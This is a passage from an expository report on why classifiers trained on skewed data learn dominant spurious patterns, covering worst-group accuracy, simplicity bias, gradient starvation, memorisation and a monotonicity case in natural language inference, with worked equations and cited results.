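# Skewed training data: why models learn only the dominant pattern, and whether knowledge from other datasets corrects it

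## What it means for training data to cover only part of a phenomenon

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cat" or "dog", or faces into "blond" or "not blond". In machine learning, the sorting rule is learned from examples. Engineers collect the examples, attach the right answer (the label) to each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. If the examples show mostly one side of what the classifier has to recognise, the model can learn a rule that works on that side and fails on the other, and the usual checks may not reveal the failure.

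The standard training procedure, empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model with the lowest average penalty over the training examples. For n examples, the quantity to minimise is

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where x is an input, y its label, f(x) the model's answer and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Each example counts once. A kind of case that makes up 1% of the examples therefore supplies 1% of the terms in the sum, however much it matters to the people who will use the model.

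Engineers also set part of the data aside before training and later measure the model's accuracy on it. This test catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it is poor at catching a skew because the held-out data comes from the same source and has the same proportions and gaps. A model that fails on every case of a kind that makes up 1% of the data loses one percentage point of accuracy on the test.

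Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) treat partial coverage as a sampling problem in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*. A model's true accuracy is its average over every input it could meet in its domain, and a test set estimates this reliably if it is a random sample of those inputs. Image collections almost never are, because curators draw up a list of categories, often with a quota for each, and fill the quotas from search engines or their own cameras. Accuracy on a biased test set, they argue, typically overstates true accuracy. They allow a few exceptions, such as all the X-rays one hospital takes in a year, but even those represent only that hospital. Their conclusion that held-out tests have little statistical foundation seems too strong, because a test set can expose one particular skew without representing everything, provided someone knows which skew to look for.

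### Rare cases, missing cases and constant companions

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The animal's shape is a *core feature*, one that is relevant to the label wherever the model is used. The setting is a *shortcut*, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what makes an animal a cat or a dog. The link between setting and label is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in these photographs but not in general. The *dominant pattern* is "indoors means cat, outdoors means dog", the rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but not across the whole phenomenon. A cat on a lawn is a *counterexample*, an example on which the dominant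 pattern gives the wrong answer. A model trained on these photographs would probably rely on the setting at least in part, because of how it is trained.

The cat on the lawn is in the data but outnumbered. Other cases are simply rare, with no shortcut involved. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45% of them come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on the collection does worse on "bridegroom" when the photograph comes from Pakistan or India. Still other cases are missing altogether, such as night scenes in a collection of daytime photographs.

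Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, fit all of this into one equation. They treat an input x as a set of core features plus an attribute a (the setting, say), and rewrite the probability of label y as

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to stay the same between training and use. The middle factor measures how much more often the attribute appears with this label than it does in general, and a spurious correlation distorts it. The last factor is how common the label is. Suppose there are equal numbers of cats and dogs and, for simplicity, leave the core features out of the middle factor. An indoor setting then multiplies the score for "cat" by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and an outdoor setting multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If cats and dogs in the wider world are equally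 likely to be indoors, both numbers should be 1. The middle factor is too low for an attribute that is rare in the training data, and it is zero for one that is missing, in which case the model can rely only on what it has learned about the core features.

If every cat in the training photographs were indoors and every dog outdoors, a rule based on shape and a rule based on setting would give the same answer for every photograph, so both would get the same score. If only 90% of the cats were indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, the remaining photographs would be evidence against the setting rule, but the photographs that fit it would outnumber them nine to one.

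Cohen-Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of change from training to use. An *in-support shift* changes only how often each kind of input appears. For example, users might mostly photograph cats outdoors and dogs indoors, while the training data contains the same combinations in different proportions. An *out-of-support shift* brings inputs that the training data could not reasonably have contained, as when a model trained on daytime photographs has to handle pictures taken at night. Natural shifts are seldom purely one or the other. Some sketches of ImageNet objects, for instance, look nearly photographic. The team therefore trained a separate classifier to tell old images from new ones and used its estimates to divide each new collection into in-support and out-of-support parts. The definition is awkward for new combinations of familiar things. If every cat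 in the training data is indoors, an outdoor cat counts as out-of-support even though cats and gardens both appear in the data.

The distinction between in-support and out-of-support shifts matters because the remedies differ. In this report, the *target dataset* is the skewed dataset for the task at hand, and *outside data* is anything not in it. One common way to use outside data is *pretraining*, in which engineers first train a model on a large general collection. They then continue training it on the target dataset, which is called *fine-tuning*. Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining can help with out-of-support shifts but does little for in-support ones.

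### Groups, and the group that fails

An average can hide a model's failure on part of the data, so researchers measure accuracy separately for each *group*, a set of examples that share a label and a second attribute, such as blond men. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

The usual illustration is CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and gender as the second attribute. *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts:

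| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **Not blond** | 71,629 training, 9,767 test | 66,874 training, 7,535 test |
| **Blond** | 22,880 training, 2,480 test | 1,387 training, 180 test |

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard image model on these photographs by minimising average loss. Its average accuracy on the test set was 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group, blond men, was 41.1%, or 74 correct out of 180. The 106 mistakes lowered average accuracy by about half a percentage point, and the model scored about 95% on the other three groups combined.

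The dominant pattern here is only that men are not blond, which is true of about 98% of the men in the training set. Three quarters of the women are not blond either. *Just Train Twice* (2021) classes non-blond women as a minority group because they go against the correlation between being female and being blond, yet they are the largest group in the collection. A group can therefore go against a correlation without being rare, though blond men are also rare.

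Sagawa and colleagues found the same gap on two other datasets. For Waterbirds, they pasted cut-out birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Average accuracy was 97.3%, and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut there is the presence of words like "never" and "nothing", which tend to appear in contradictions. Average accuracy was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%. Because the team made the Waterbirds images, they could measure the small groups properly with a test set that spread each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds. They could not do this for CelebA, where a figure based on 180 men is rough.

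Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if someone has already identified the second attribute that defines the groups. If the dataset had recorded hair colour but not gender, the 94.8% average accuracy would have hidden the model's errors on blond men.

### A skew that the test set shared

A case from computer algebra shows how long such a failure can go unnoticed. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition is an algorithm that takes a set of polynomials and divides the space of their variables into cells, so that each polynomial stays positive, negative or zero throughout a cell. Someone has to choose the order in which the algorithm eliminates the variables. Every order gives a correct result, but the running time can vary greatly. *Revisiting Variable Ordering for Real Quantifier Elimination using Machine Learning* (Hester, Hitaj and colleagues, 2023) gives a problem in four variables that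 takes 5 seconds with one ordering and 93 seconds with another.

A problem with three variables has six possible variable orderings, and from 2014 onwards researchers trained classifiers to pick the fastest, with apparently good results. *Data Augmentation for Mathematical Objects* (del Río and England, 2023) reports that in a dataset of 1,019 problems, most of them from real applications, the ordering x₁, x₂, x₃ was the fastest 406 times and x₂, x₃, x₁ only 51 times. This imbalance came from the way the problems happened to be written down, because the variable names are arbitrary. Swapping x₁ and x₂ throughout a problem also swaps them in its fastest ordering, so the new label can be found without computing anything again.

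Because of that symmetry, del Río and England could easily build a fair test. They shuffled the variable names at random to get a balanced dataset of the same size, and made an augmented dataset with all six versions of every problem. They then trained five ordinary kinds of classifier. A random guess is right about 17% of the time.

| Classifier | Skewed training, skewed test | Skewed training, balanced test | Balanced training, balanced test | Augmented training, balanced test |
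|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Decision tree | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The models trained on skewed data scored between 19 and 30 percentage points lower on the balanced test than on the skewed one. With 204 test problems, chance accounts for only three or four points either way, so it doesn't explain the drop. A model with no understanding of polynomials could score 39% on the skewed test by always answering x₁, x₂, x₃, but the same answer would score 15% on the balanced test. The classifiers all stayed above a random guess, so some of what they had learned was sound, but much of their apparent skill came from knowing which answer was most common.

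Hester and colleagues independently found the same thing in 6,895 problems drawn mainly from the records of a theorem prover called MetiTarski. Their classifiers scored 53% to 59% on a held-out test from the original data and 29% to 34% on a balanced set of 41,370 problems. The second range is inflated because the balanced set includes the original problems, most of which the models had trained on. The reported figures imply an accuracy of roughly 21% to 29% on the rest of the balanced set.

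The ordinary test also overstated performance because many problems in the collection differ from one another by a single coefficient, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. In *Lessons on Datasets and Paradigms in Machine Learning for Symbolic Computation*, del Río and England (2024) removed the probable duplicates, which reduced 5,599 problems to 1,019. They also warn that an imbalance may go unnoticed when the test data have a similar one.

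In *Explainable AI Insights for Symbolic Computation* (2023), only one of four models on a similar task, the decision tree, suffered badly from the imbalance. The other three did about as well with balanced and unbalanced data, and still beat the heuristics that human experts had designed. How much a skew affects a model evidently depends on the model and the set-up. Still, *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) accepts the main finding that the earlier models were learning the bias and that augmentation restores the lost accuracy. Researchers have since built much larger synthetic datasets and pretrained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) for the task. The survey lists how well random polynomials represent real ones as an open question.

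The criticism of the old models depends on a judgement about what the whole phenomenon is. Del Río and England see little reason to think that problems in general favour one variable ordering, but they grant that a model should sometimes learn an uneven distribution. If a classifier were only ever used for MetiTarski, with its conventions for naming variables, the skewed test would be the right one.

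### Neighbouring problems

*Class imbalance* means that some labels are more common than others. Yang and colleagues find only this skew in a set of clinical notes labeled by whether the patient died. The polynomial data also have a class imbalance, which did harm because it was an accident of notation that carried no information about new problems. But data can be skewed without class imbalance. The cat-and-dog collection may hold as many cats as dogs, and a model trained on it may still misclassify the cat on the lawn.

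*Label noise* means that some of the recorded answers are wrong. When one variable ordering takes 12.43 seconds and another takes 12.47, a brief slowdown in the computer can determine which one the dataset records as the fastest. Such errors are spread across the whole dataset, whereas the skew in CelebA would remain even if every label were correct.

*Overfitting* is a closer description. A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and much worse on new ones from the same source. The CelebA model did this with blond men, with accuracy of 99.9% in training and 41.1% in the test. But an experiment by Sagawa and colleagues suggests that overfitting on a small group doesn't explain the whole failure. They retrained the model with a strong penalty on large weights to keep it from memorising. This nearly closed the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group, but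 both were low, at 40.4% and 37.8%, while average test accuracy was 95.8%.

*Unfairness between people* overlaps with incomplete coverage, but either can occur without the other. A model that misclassifies ducks, for example, is not unfair to any person. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues who each find that a model performs badly for women. One adds more photographs of women to the training data for a smile detector, and the problem improves. The other adds more women to the data for a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from past human ratings, but nothing changes because the ratings were a poor measure of qualification. A model can even reflect the world accurately and still be objectionable. In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, and whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that share is not a question about coverage.

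Suresh and Guttag use the term *representation bias* for training data with too few examples from some part of the range of inputs. Bad sampling is often the cause, as when data collected through a smartphone app misses people who don't own one. But Suresh and Guttag point out that a sample that matches the population can have the same defect. If a group makes up 5% of the population, it makes up about 5% of such a sample, and the model is likely to be less reliable for that group. Out of 1,000 examples, about 50 come from the minority. A model that got all 50 wrong and everything else right would score 95%, and would score about the same on a test set that also matched the population. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would give the model about 500 minority examples to learn from, which may well help, but their weight in the average loss would still be about 5%.

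## Why training settles on the dominant pattern

The small share of the average loss that comes from rare cases doesn't fully explain why a model gets them wrong. If a cat-and-dog classifier learned to recognise the animals' shapes perfectly, it would classify every image correctly, including the cat on the lawn, and its average loss would be lower than that of a classifier relying on the setting. Two causes can keep training from producing such a classifier. Sometimes the core feature, here the animal's shape, is hard to read, and the shortcut, here the setting, is the better predictor in the training data. In other cases the core feature would give the right answer every time, but training still produces a model that relies on the shortcut. A better way of minimising the average loss might help in the second case, but it can't help in the first, because the model with the lowest average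 loss relies on the shortcut.

### When the shortcut is the better predictor

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, equally often. The model sees two features that also take the values +1 and −1: a shortcut s, which equals the label in 95% of cases, and a core feature c, which equals it in 90%. Given the label, the two features err independently. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the label being +1 are

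ln [P(y = +1 | s, c) / P(y = −1 | s, c)] = s × ln(0.95/0.05) + c × ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.94s + 2.20c

where 2.94 is ln 19 and 2.20 is ln 9. The best possible rule answers +1 when this sum is positive and −1 when it is negative. Whenever the two features disagree, the sum takes the sign of s, because 2.94 is larger than 2.20.

| Shortcut | Core feature | Share of examples | Best rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
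| Right | Right | 85.5% | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 9.5% | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 4.5% | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | Wrong |

The rule scores 95% overall and 0% on the counterexamples, even though the core feature indicates the right answer in nine out of ten of them. The core feature affects only the model's confidence, which is 99.4% when the features agree and 68% when they don't. A rule that used only the core feature would score 90% both overall and on the counterexamples. Minimising average loss will never produce that rule, because its overall accuracy is five points lower. More data of the same kind won't help, since even with unlimited data the weights would approach 2.94 for the shortcut and 2.20 for the core feature. If the shortcut matched the label in only 85% of cases, its weight would fall to 1.73 and the model would follow the core feature when the two disagree.

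Colored MNIST, a benchmark made from handwritten digits, has this structure. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape can predict at most 75% of them, while an added red or green tint matches the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in another. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a network on these images in the ordinary way. It scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on a test in which the tint matched the label only 10% of the time. The same procedure scored 73.0% with grey images, so the network was able to learn the shapes. (A training score of 91.1% is more than tint and shape together can account for, so the network must also have memorised some individual digits.)

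More recent theory supports the idea that a shortcut can be useful. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a shortcut and its test loss, which implies that using a spurious correlation can improve performance on new data from the same source. The paper measures reliance by the covariance between the true label and the model's output when the input keeps the shortcut but not the original core features.

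### Simplicity bias

In many of the tasks where models fail, though, the core feature is fairly clear. A person would rarely need the background to identify the bird in a Waterbirds image. To explain these failures, researchers have looked at gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss.

Networks trained this way tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. Researchers had mostly treated this *simplicity bias* as a virtue, because simple rules often carry over to new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour is simple and works on everything except polar bears. Using shape would handle the polar bears too, but needs a more complicated boundary between the classes. The paper defines a feature's simplicity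 as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that gets the best accuracy from that feature alone. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, while separating classes that alternate in five bands takes four.

In one experiment, researchers joined handwritten digits to photographs, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs could be used to tell the two classes apart. But when the researchers trained four standard kinds of image network on the joined images and then shuffled the photographs among the test images, the networks' answers didn't change. Shuffling the digits instead reduced the networks to guessing. The digits predicted the class slightly better than the photographs did, which weakens this result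 a little, but the same thing happened with artificial data in which both kinds of feature predicted the class perfectly.

A further test showed that the networks weren't using the best predictor. The team built data with one simple feature that could give 95% accuracy and many seven-band features that could each give 100%. Small networks scored 94% to 95% on new data, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the team shuffled the simple feature so that it no longer predicted the labels. When the team removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the seven-band features and scored 100%. So the networks could learn a better rule, but they didn't when the simple feature was present, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. The networks trained with the simple feature still scored 98% or more on their training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the examples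 that the simple feature didn't predict correctly.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Its d inputs consist of a simple feature, a three-band feature and random noise. During training, the weights on the three-band feature barely move from their starting values, while those on the simple feature become roughly √d times larger than them. The proof assumes a particular loss function, small random initial weights and a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d². In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

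The idea that real shortcuts are usually simple is a hypothesis, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, but it is plausible for colours and backgrounds. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can also make a model do worse on groups whose examples are more complex for it, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

### Gradient starvation

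Simplicity bias describes which features a network learns. Learning one feature can also hold back another, an effect called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of less frequent ones.

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a model output f, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−yf)). The product yf, called the margin, is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The strength with which an example pulls on the weights is

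α = 1 / (1 + e^(yf))

Under logistic loss, the factor that scales an example's gradient is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It falls to 0.047 at a margin of 3 and to 0.007 at a margin of 5. An example that the model already classifies confidently therefore has almost no further effect on training, whichever feature produced the confidence.

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier first learns only the setting, which is right for 90 photographs out of 100. The setting's weight settles at ln 9, or 2.20. α is then 0.1 for each of the 90 photographs that fit the dominant pattern and 0.9 for each of the 10 counterexamples. The total pull towards learning the animals' shapes has dropped from 50 (100 × 0.5) to 18 (90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9). If the setting were right for 99 photographs, the pull would drop to about 2. If it were never wrong, the pull would shrink towards zero. Pezeshki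 and colleagues compare this extreme case to learning chess from a book in which a red arrow marks every best move. A network that follows the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so nothing pushes it to learn chess.

To make this precise, Pezeshki and colleagues treat a very wide network as linear in its parameters θ, so that its outputs are Φθ for a fixed matrix Φ. They multiply each row of Φ by the example's label and split the result into separate directions by a singular value decomposition, USVᵀ. Each direction counts as a feature. Feature j has a strength sⱼ, and uᵢⱼ is the weight of that feature in example i. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the parameters, the trained network's response to feature j is

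zⱼ* = (sⱼ² / λ) × (u₁ⱼα₁ + u₂ⱼα₂ + … + uₙⱼαₙ)

The response to a feature therefore depends on the feature's own strength and on how much the examples containing it still contribute to the gradient. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 reduces the response to feature 2 (dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0). The team proves that this happens when feature 1 is stronger and the two features overlap slightly in the same examples. The proof covers only two classes and two features, and its linear approximation ignores how real networks change their features during training.

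The experiments also tested cases outside those assumptions. In a two-dimensional toy problem, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The team then moved the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual safeguards against overfitting made no difference.

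The team also penalized the outputs instead of the parameters, which in their theory stops one feature from starving another. Accuracy on the Colored MNIST test rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell by three points. These results are weaker evidence for starvation than they appear. Training accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 91.1% to 70.0%, as one would expect when the shortcut is the better predictor, and the team tuned the method on the test environment. For CelebA, they tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, so some of the gain may come from the model answering "blond" more often.

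### Failure with a simple and perfect core feature

The experiments on simplicity bias depend on a complicated core feature. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks without that complication, in which a linear rule on the core features is always right and the shortcut is sometimes wrong. The core features have the same distribution in training and in use. The shortcut takes two values during training and is independent of the core features once the label is known.

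In the simplest such task, a single core feature equals the label. The maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training example, then gives the shortcut no weight, even if only a few counterexamples exist. A correlation between the shortcut and the label is therefore evidently not enough to cause the failure. But in real data the core feature has many dimensions, and Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples with a margin of 1. They treat this as a fact about the data and don't explain it, though they suspect that larger samples include more odd and difficult examples.

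This creates what they call a *geometric skew*. Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the smallest weights that fit every training example using only core features, and ‖w_min‖ the size needed for the counterexamples alone. Because the counterexamples are few, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller. A classifier can save on weights by using the shortcut for the majority and small core-feature weights for the rest, and the maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights. If r is the ratio ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, the weight on a shortcut with values +1 and −1 satisfies

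1 − 2√r ≤ w_shortcut ≤ 1/r − 1

With r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into a wrong answer. With r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, so the same reversal does little harm.

A *statistical skew* also arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, every example has equal weight in the gradient, so the first step changes the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples the shortcut gets right. For p = 0.9, that is 0.8. Later steps can undo this, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls, and the shortcut's contribution relative to the core features declines only about as fast as 1/ln t after t steps. At that rate, halving it would require increasing training from a thousand steps to a million.

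To isolate the statistical effect, the team made two copies of each training image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that didn't. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change where the examples lie, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the shortcut, for both handwritten digits and photographs of objects.

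The theorems cover linear classifiers, which don't fail on the tasks studied when both skews are absent. Deep networks can fail in less obvious ways. In one experiment, the researchers gave most images in a cat-and-dog dataset a bluish tint and the rest a greenish one, with no link between tint and label. Accuracy still fell by about 20 points or more when all the test images were greenish. The researchers traced the drop to a correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which no one would see by looking at the images.

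### How large models memorise the exceptions

In the starvation example, the 10 counterexamples supplied half of the remaining pull. That pull could eventually teach the model what a cat looks like, even if it learns rare counterexamples slowly, as the language model BERT does. But a large model can instead reduce its loss by fitting each counterexample separately. That would explain why the CelebA model did so much better on the blond men in its training data than on new ones.

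*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan et al., 2020) shows how a linear model can memorize exceptions to a shortcut and still rely on it. Each input contains a core feature, a shortcut and many noise features, which stand for the incidental details of a photograph. With enough noise features, any two examples have almost no details in common. The model can therefore correct its answer for one photograph of a cat on a lawn by using that photograph's details, without affecting its other answers. A new photograph of a cat on a lawn has different details, so the correction doesn't apply and the model uses the shortcut.

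A model can rely on either the shortcut or the core feature and memorise the examples that feature gets wrong. Training favours the option with less to memorise, because each memorised example makes the weights larger and training ends at the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose that in 1,000 photographs of animals, the setting (the shortcut) is misleading in 100 and the animal's shape (the core feature) is too blurred or hidden to read in 150. The model has to memorise 100 photographs if it relies on the setting and 150 if it relies on shape, so training favours the setting. More generally, the squared size of the weights grows with the number of counterexamples if the model uses the shortcut, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses a noisy core feature. This argument applies only when the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, which is not the case in the tasks of Nagarajan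 and colleagues.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of model size by training networks of different widths on CelebA, giving small groups extra weight in the loss. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in the test. The widest networks made no errors in training but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in the test, although their average accuracy was better. On artificial data, the harm from greater network size disappeared when the groups were equally large. Without the extra weight, worst-group accuracy was poor at every network size, so these results don't mean that small models are safe in general.

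*Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) reports the same memorisation on a different task, recognising smiles in CelebA when gender and age are both shortcuts. Errors on the training counterexamples fell almost to zero over 30 passes through the data. A low training error on counterexamples is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the core feature.

### When memorising is the right thing to do

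Memorising an example can also help a model classify new ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers classes made up of many subtypes, such as "bird", which includes many species seen from many angles. A few subtypes are common and a *long tail* are rare, so a dataset may contain only one example of some. Feldman defines the memorisation of an example as the probability that a model gets it right when trained on all the data, minus that probability when the example is left out.

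A single odd example may be a useless outlier, or the only specimen of a subtype that will turn up again. From one example, the learning algorithm can't tell which. If it refuses to fit such examples, it also loses the useful ones. In Feldman's model, each example that appears once and that the algorithm fails to fit adds at least

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

to the expected error, compared with the best possible algorithm. Here α is the frequency of a subtype (not the pull of an example, as above), n is the number of training examples and E is an average over the possible frequencies. The formula gives the expected frequency of a subtype that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, where the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their subtype, and an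 algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

The argument assumes that a model can't classify a subtype well before seeing an example of it, and that learning one example improves its answers on others of the same subtype. The second assumption distinguishes this case from the memorised cat on the lawn. Memorising a photograph of a rare heron helps the model classify other herons if it stores something about the heron, but not if it stores only the pattern of the reeds.

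Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for evidence in real data by training thousands of models on random subsets. In ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference was modest, partly because the memorised examples include mislabelled ones. More direct evidence came from 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, that depended strongly on particular memorised training images. Of these, 1,298 depended on only one training image, and in most pairs the test and training images looked alike.

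Later work extends and qualifies the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), accepts that memorisation is necessary in the settings the proofs cover, but says it is unclear how far the results apply to more typical datasets. It also warns that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong.

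### Models that are too small

A model with too little capacity can't memorise the exceptions and may also be unable to represent the rule that covers them. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, studied how models predict an outcome that is uncommon overall and even rarer in one group. Their *underestimation score* is the share of the group for whom the model predicts the outcome, divided by the share who actually have it. A score below 1 means the model predicts the outcome less often than it occurs in that group.

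The researchers used Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000. About 24% of all the people and 11% of the women earn that much. The researchers compared two models that add up the answers of small decision trees, one with 5 trees and one with 50. Both predicted too few high earners, especially among women, and the smaller model was worse. It predicted a high salary for only 6% of women, which gives a score of about 0.55 (6% divided by 11%). Yet the two models' overall accuracies were 85% and 86%, so accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished them.

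When predicting reoffending from the records of 7,214 defendants, a decision tree with 30 end points was more accurate on new cases than one with 1,349, but it underestimated reoffending among white defendants more severely. The records predict reoffending poorly, and the larger tree had fitted noise. On two smaller datasets, strong penalties on a neural network's weights had a similar effect to keeping the tree small. This is consistent with the heavily penalised CelebA model, which got most blond men wrong even in training.

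These experiments are preliminary, and the score counts predictions whether or not they are for the right people. A model could score 1 by predicting high salaries for the wrong women. Cunningham and Delany also found that three tree-based methods with default settings showed no underestimation on the two smaller datasets, while four other common methods did.

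## A worked case: language models that learn one direction of inference

MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" tend to mark contradictions, has a second, more severe skew. When an inference in it depends on replacing one phrase with another, the replacement nearly always goes from the specific to the general. Models trained on MultiNLI make systematic mistakes on sentences that require the opposite direction. The correct rule is known exactly from logic, so researchers can generate thousands of counterexamples and measure the effect of adding them to the training data.

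### "Some", "no" and "every"

The MultiNLI task is called *natural language inference*. The first sentence of each pair is the premise, and the second is the hypothesis. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", because every dog is an animal. "No dogs bark" entails "No puppies bark" but not "No animals bark". Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, uses these sentences to illustrate *monotonicity*, which is how replacing part of a sentence with a more general or more specific phrase affects its truth. A position is *upward* monotone if the more general phrase keeps the sentence true, and *downward* monotone if the more specific one does.

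Let A be the set of things in the first phrase (dogs) and V the set in the second (things that bark).

- "Some A are V" means that A and V have a member in common. Enlarging either set can't remove that member, so both positions are upward.
- "No A are V" means that they have no member in common. Shrinking either set can't create one, so both positions are downward.
- "Every A is V" means that A lies wholly inside V. This stays true if A shrinks or V grows, so the first position is downward and the second is upward.

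"Every person bought a movie ticket" entails "Every young person bought a ticket", which narrows "person" to "young person" and broadens "movie ticket" to "ticket". If "most" replaces "every", neither narrowing nor broadening the first phrase gives a valid inference.

Putting one downward context inside another reverses the direction again. "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner", because "not" cancels the effect of "all". A position is downward if it is inside an odd number of downward contexts, and upward otherwise. Many other expressions create downward contexts, including "without", "rarely", "deny" and "if". To apply the rule, a model has to find these words (the *operators*), work out which part of the sentence each one governs, and keep track of the reversals.

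In MultiNLI's dominant pattern, a more general hypothesis follows from the premise and a more specific one doesn't. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) reports only 77 downward inferences among the roughly 392,000 training pairs, or about one in 5,100. A model that got all 77 wrong would lose 0.02 percentage points of training accuracy. By comparison, waterbirds on land made up more than 1% of the Waterbirds training images.

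The operators are common. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi (2026) ran an automatic tagger on 10,000 MultiNLI evaluation hypotheses, and it marked 3,329 as containing a downward or non-monotone operator. The exact number depends on disputed classifications. For example, Choi's tagger treats "many" as non-monotone, while Yanaka and colleagues count it as upward. But a sentence can contain "no" without the inference depending on the direction that "no" sets. Yanaka and colleagues found 1,700 training pairs with "no" or "never" in both sentences, and most were not downward inferences.

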